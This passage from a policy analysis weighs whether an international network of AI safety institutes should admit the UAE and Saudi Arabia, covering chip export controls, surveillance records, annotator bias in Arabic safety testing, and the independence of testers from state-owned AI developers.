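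Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, has defended the change and objected to "inaccurate" commentary about it (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 benefits from the change, so its record will matter more than his defence. American officials stationed in the UAE monitor trade in sensitive goods and may learn whether any chips reach buyers who shouldn't have them. The department's April 2027 decision on G42 and Core42 will be another sign of that record, though it may depend more on who owns the companies than on how well they have protected the chips.

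The most relevant evidence for the Network would be the Emirati laboratory's record of handling test material. A member could share a moderately sensitive data set with the laboratory, check who opened it, and decide later whether to share anything more dangerous.

### Surveillance and human rights

Neither state is a democracy, and both governments have used digital systems to watch or control people. Abu Dhabi has a video surveillance system called Falcon Eye, and Dubai has one called Oyoon. Saudi Arabia's Absher platform for government services has let male guardians control women's travel. Some members may not want to make such governments look more respectable by admitting them.

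One reply is that the Network compares test methods and doesn't judge how its members govern. Its mission statement sets no human rights conditions, and a cybersecurity benchmark wouldn't help anyone operate surveillance cameras. CSET is more hopeful that the American AI deals could spread democratic values in the Gulf, but only if they are governed effectively and the US keeps its leverage. The Network has much less leverage than a government that controls the supply of chips.

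If human annotators again had the final say in an Arabic exercise, Saudi annotators who followed Saudi law might reject a response that helped someone criticise the government. A model could then get a better safety score for being more obedient to the state.

Before admitting anyone, the members could test how serious this concern is by giving the same Arabic responses to annotators in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi and to Arabic speakers in London and Paris, then comparing their decisions on privacy, politics and crime. If the groups mostly agreed, the concern would shrink. If they didn't, the members could report each group's results separately or leave out the disputed prompts.

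### Testing state-owned developers

A tester in either country might have to publish poor results for a company with a very powerful chairman. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs HUMAIN. TII, another developer, is part of the government.

Existing members aren't completely independent of their countries' AI developers either. Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that critics already thought some institutes were too close to AI companies. The French state investment bank is partnering with Mistral AI on the campus planned near Paris. But an official in Paris who criticised a Mistral model wouldn't be criticising a company chaired by the head of government.

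Joint testing offers some protection because other members can repeat the tests. If an Emirati team found a Falcon model much safer than the British and Japanese teams did, it would have to explain the difference. This is a good reason to admit the UAE, since outsiders can't easily check tests that its laboratory runs alone and doesn't publish. The protection is weaker for closed models, which other members can test thoroughly only if the developers give them access.

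The members could also require the tester to be separate from the developers. The Commerce Department made a similar distinction in July, when it approved Emirati government agencies to receive chips but didn't extend that approval to state-owned corporations. The Network could share material with a named agency on the condition that the agency doesn't pass it to TII, G42 or HUMAIN.

To judge whether such a separation is real, members would need to know who appoints and pays the tester's director, and whether the tester can publish without the developer's consent. The tester's published results would be even better evidence. The Emirati laboratory isn't known to have published any, and Saudi Arabia has no comparable testing body. If a tester in either country found a serious flaw in a Falcon model or in HUMAIN Chat, published the finding and kept its director, members would have good reason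 to trust its other results.
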